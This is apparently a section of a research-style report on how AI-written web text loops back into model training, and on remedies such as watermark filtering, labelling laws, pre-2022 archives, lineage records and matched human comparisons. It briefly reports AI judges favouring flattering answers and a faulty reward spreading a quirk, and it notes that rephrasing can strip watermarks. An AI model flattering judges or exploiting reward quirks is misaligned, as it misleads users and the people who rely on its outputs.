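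For this reason, watermarks work poorly on short texts, facts and code. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that its method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, leaves little trace when Claude only corrects someone's grammar. Light editing of Claude's text probably doesn't remove the mark, but replacing every word does. The researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that rephrasing with an unmarked model can also remove it. Mixing marked text with other text is less of a problem for newer methods. Sander and colleagues' detector looks for marked passages within a document, and it still detected them with high confidence when there was ten times as much other text.

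Filtering out all watermarked text would remove people's ideas along with the model's phrasing. An article that a person wrote and Claude translated carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word of a translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press releases that people drafted and Claude cleaned up could carry it too.

The most practical use is for a developer to remove its own models' text, since it has the key. Suppose AI systems wrote half of a crawl and one company's models wrote 10% of it. If the company removes nine-tenths of its models' text, their share falls from 10% to about 1%, but λ falls only from 50% to 45%. This nearly breaks the company's loop through the web, but habits that its models share with other companies' models would still return through those models' text.

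### Testing a model for marked training data

A model that trains on watermarked text can pick up a faint trace of the watermark, an effect researchers call radioactivity. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that when watermarked answers made up as little as 5% of the fine-tuning text, a test detected their use with a p-value below 0.00001. According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), the power of such tests depends on the watermark's strength, the share of marked text, the model's size and the fine-tuning method.

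Developers could use this test to find out whether an older chatbot's text got past their filters. A positive result would be direct evidence that published text reaches a later model's training, a step of the loop that researchers can currently only infer. It would not show whether the text changed a reward model's preferences. The test is also harder to apply to pretraining than to fine-tuning, because marked text may be a tiny share of a far larger corpus.

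### The problem of open-weight models

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers control how it picks words, so they can switch off an ordinary watermark. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead changes the model's final layer so that the model itself slightly favours certain words. Its test caught at least 99% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the developer has to keep the original layer secret, so the method can't protect models whose original weights are already public.

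Further training weakens such marks, even when nobody is trying to remove them. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), recall for the best method fell to 43% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics and to 17% after 1,500. A newer method in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) still detected 60% to 66% of marked texts after 1,000 steps on ordinary web text, compared with 17% to 19% for an older method.

With watermarks, R in the filtering formula is the share of AI text that comes from watermarked models times the detector's recall on that text. If watermarked models write 70% of AI text and the detector catches 80% of it after ordinary editing, R is 0.56. A crawl with a λ of 0.50 would still be about 31% AI-written after filtering.

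### Do labelling laws reach training data?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI output in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), to older ones since 2 December. Text already in circulation before August needs no mark, according to another law firm, Cobalt. Most of the AI text that detector studies have already found on the web will therefore remain unmarked.

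The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. One of the code's chairs explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Many forum comments are shorter than 200 tokens, so the rule does not cover some of the text that readers vote on.

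The code is voluntary, but the legal duty also applies to providers that did not sign it. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the section for providers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make leading open-weight models, are not on the list. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the code suggested that open-weight models should carry marks in their weights. The final text encourages but does not require developers to watermark at the model level.

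Limited access to detectors is the largest obstacle for training pipelines. The code lets companies restrict their text-watermark detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers. Anthropic watermarks the output of most of its current and recent models, but *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes detection as a private preview for eligible organizations and for selected companies that must check their own Claude output. A rival that wants to filter Claude's text out of a web crawl is in neither group. Opening the detectors to everyone would be risky, because people could then edit a text until the watermark was no longer detected.

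The code requires a company that replaces its detector to make sure the new one still recognizes old marks. This rule will matter more in later years, because it should keep today's marked text identifiable in future crawls.

Visible labels help even less. The EU requires them for AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on some AI text and hidden ones in file metadata, but copying the text into a web page can remove both. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, not text.

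Labelling laws mainly help developers recognize their own text. No developer appears to have published evidence that it uses other companies' watermarks to filter training data.

### Archives from before 2022

A developer can avoid most detection problems by using text archived before chatbots became common. Earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had written very little of the web by then, so λ in that text is close to zero.

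The date that matters is when the archive saved the page, because a page dated 2019 may contain text that somebody added last week. The saved date matters for votes too, since a forum's vote counts saved in 2021 come from readers who had seen few chatbot answers, while today's counts for the same posts include later voters.

Archives protect the base model and any reward derived from how likely a text is. They can still contain older errors, such as the faulty scans behind "vegetative electron microscopy". They also lack recent events, programming tools and slang, so developers will want to add new text. To keep the AI-written share of the whole mixture at or below 10%, new text can make up at most 30% of the mixture if AI systems write 33% of the new text, and at most 20% if they write half of it.

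The human signal in an archive also goes out of date. If readers' own approval of a habit falls by 0.03 points a year, a reward model that learned only from 2021 data would overrate the habit by 0.15 points by 2026. If the current human signal is 0.10 and b is 0.5, a loop that uses new data settles at 0.20 and overrates the habit by only 0.10. The archive would be the worse choice in this case, even though it contains no feedback.

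Recent human judgements can correct this without much new web text. Wang and colleagues studied training on a growing mixture of human and AI text, and showed that accurately correcting a bias in the human data keeps an early bias from persisting. Pretraining on archived text and training the reward model on fresh human comparisons would follow that approach, though their theorem does not cover reward models.

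### Records of lineage

A lineage record shows who or what wrote a text, when, and which model family was involved, along with the same facts about every judgement of that text. Developers can use these records to stop a reward model from learning from policies trained on its scores, or from later models that learned from those policies' output.

This lowers b directly. Suppose the next bonus for maxims is 0.1 from readers, plus 0.2 times the company's own bonus, plus 0.3 times the average bonus at other companies. If all companies have the same bonus, that bonus settles at 0.20. If each company excludes only its own descendants, the bonus settles at 0.14. For it to reach 0.10, the companies would also have to recognize and exclude one another's text.

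Records are easiest to keep inside a company. OpenAI found mentions of goblins in its fine-tuning data by keyword search. With a lineage record, it could also have found every output that the faulty reward had shaped, including those that never mentioned a goblin. The experiments with owl-loving models suggest that such outputs can still influence a new model, especially if it shares a base model with the old one.

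On the open web, few such records exist. The EU code encourages companies to include the provider's name, the system and the time in a file's metadata, and lets them add the model version. But free-form text can't carry metadata. The code also lets companies keep logs of their output, which they could use to check a crawl. Because these logs raise privacy problems, the code limits how long companies can keep them and gives users control over what is stored. If one company secretly distills another's model by training on its answers, the record will give the wrong model family.

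A rule against learning from descendants' text needs an exception for text that people have judged independently. Wolf and colleagues reduced over-optimization by collecting new judgements of the current policy's answers, and a ban on all descendants' text would discard those corrections. The rule should exclude text whose only support is that a model wrote it or a related model approved of it.

### Judgements that people really made

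A person's judgement of AI-written text can still carry information about human preferences, because the judgement comes from the person. Suppose a chatbot writes two versions of an answer, identical except that one ends with a maxim, and people who don't care about maxims choose between them. They will pick each version about half the time, however often the chatbot uses maxims elsewhere. Although AI wrote all of the text, these comparisons don't pass an earlier reward model's bonus for maxims on to the next one.

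With 400 such choices, the 95% margin of error on the bonus is about 0.20 points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.04. The developer has to create pairs that differ in the habit, because a policy that always uses maxims will not produce them. The method also can't undo how years of reading chatbot text have changed people's taste.

The human judges may use language models themselves, though. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of paid online workers on a summarization task used a language model. Asking workers not to and disabling copy and paste together cut this by about half. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so the share may be lower for preference data, but models have also become much easier to use since then.

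Hidden AI judgements in supposedly human data restore the feedback. If 30% of the choices come from a model that shares the old bonus of 0.41 for maxims, and the rest come from people who are indifferent to maxims, the text with the maxim wins 53% of the time. The new bonus is then about 0.12, so b is about 0.3.

Questions with known answers once caught careless workers, but workers can now have a chatbot answer them. A better check would use pairs of answers between which people and AI judges tend to choose differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people picked the more flattering answer about half the time, and AI judges roughly 80% of the time. If a batch of workers picks the flattering answer 59% of the time, about 30% of their choices may come from AI. With 1,000 choices, the margin of error on that estimate is about 10 percentage points. The check fails if the workers themselves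 like flattery more than the people in the study did.

Supervised sessions would give stronger assurance but cost more. Even ordinary human comparisons cost a dollar or more each, so 100,000 would cost at least $100,000, a small sum for a leading AI company. Spending some of the budget on pairs that differ only in a suspected habit would probably achieve more than buying the same number of ordinary comparisons.

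### What if the AI text is good?

Filtering out AI text also removes useful material. Vu and colleagues' models learned new subjects from each other's output, and Tice and colleagues made a model behave better by adding documents that language models had written. In the first filtering example, the developer would lose 30.5% of the corpus to lower λ from 0.50 to 0.29, including some correct explanations and working code.

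Removing AI text may also help little if a model only imitates its training text. In the earlier example of Wang and colleagues' theorem, AI text does not slow learning as long as people write more than half of each addition, so raising the human share from just over 50% to 71% would not improve the guarantee. Removal matters more when a reward model amplifies patterns in its training text, because a lower AI share can then stop a quirk from sustaining itself.

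Developers can avoid much of this trade-off by treating AI text differently according to its use. A program can check a mathematical proof or a piece of code, so approving it doesn't depend on any model's preferences. Watermarks also work worst on such text, so checking it is more practical than filtering it. For explanations and advice, a developer could keep good AI text in pretraining but not count its frequency, or an AI judge's approval, as evidence that people like its style. Some stylistic habits would still reach the reward model through its base model, and developers would have to correct them with matched human comparisons.

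| Practice | Quantity it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering with a detector | Lowers λ | Misses much AI-rewritten text, and what remains may contain more of a quirk |
| Filtering by watermark | Lowers λ, mainly for a company's own text | Other companies' keys are private, and open-weight models often carry no lasting mark |
| Labelling laws | Could lower λ by making AI text identifiable | Older text has no marks, and few developers can use the detectors |
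| Archives from before 2022 | Brings λ close to zero and fixes s at its old value | Knowledge and tastes go out of date |
| Lineage records | Lowers b | Hard to keep on the open web, and other companies' models can pass on the same habits |
| Verified human judgements | Measures s better and lowers b | Costly, and some annotators use AI |
| Matched pairs that differ in one habit | Measures s for that habit | The developer must already suspect the habit |
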